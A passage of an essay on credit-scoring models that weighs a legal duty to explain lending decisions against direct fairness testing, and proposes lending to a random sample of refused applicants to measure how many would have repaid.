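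A duty to explain may also lead lenders to choose a less accurate model because it is easier to describe, and some customers will then be refused loans they would have got under the more accurate one. Krishnan would add that most people want fair treatment more than an explanation, so the law should test for fairness directly.

One answer is that a test measures how a system treats people in general, but the law also protects individuals. A credit model that was right about 98% of applicants would pass most tests and could still be wrong about CK. To contest the decision, she needs to know what it was based on. She might then find a wrong address in her file, which no test of the model's average accuracy would reveal.

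Testing is also harder for lending than for braking. When a car hits an obstacle on a test track, the failure is obvious. But a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the only mistakes in its records are loans that weren't repaid. A model that wrongly rejected thousands of reliable borrowers could look excellent because nearly everyone it accepted repaid.

Lenders could fix part of this by lending to a small random sample of the people they would normally refuse. A bank that refuses 10,000 people a year could lend to 200 of them. If 150 repay, the bank has good evidence that about three-quarters of the people it turns away would have repaid. It could then lower its cut-off or replace the model, and a regulator could require it to do so without inspecting the model. The other 9,800 people would still not know whether they were among the reliable borrowers,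 or which part of their file to dispute.
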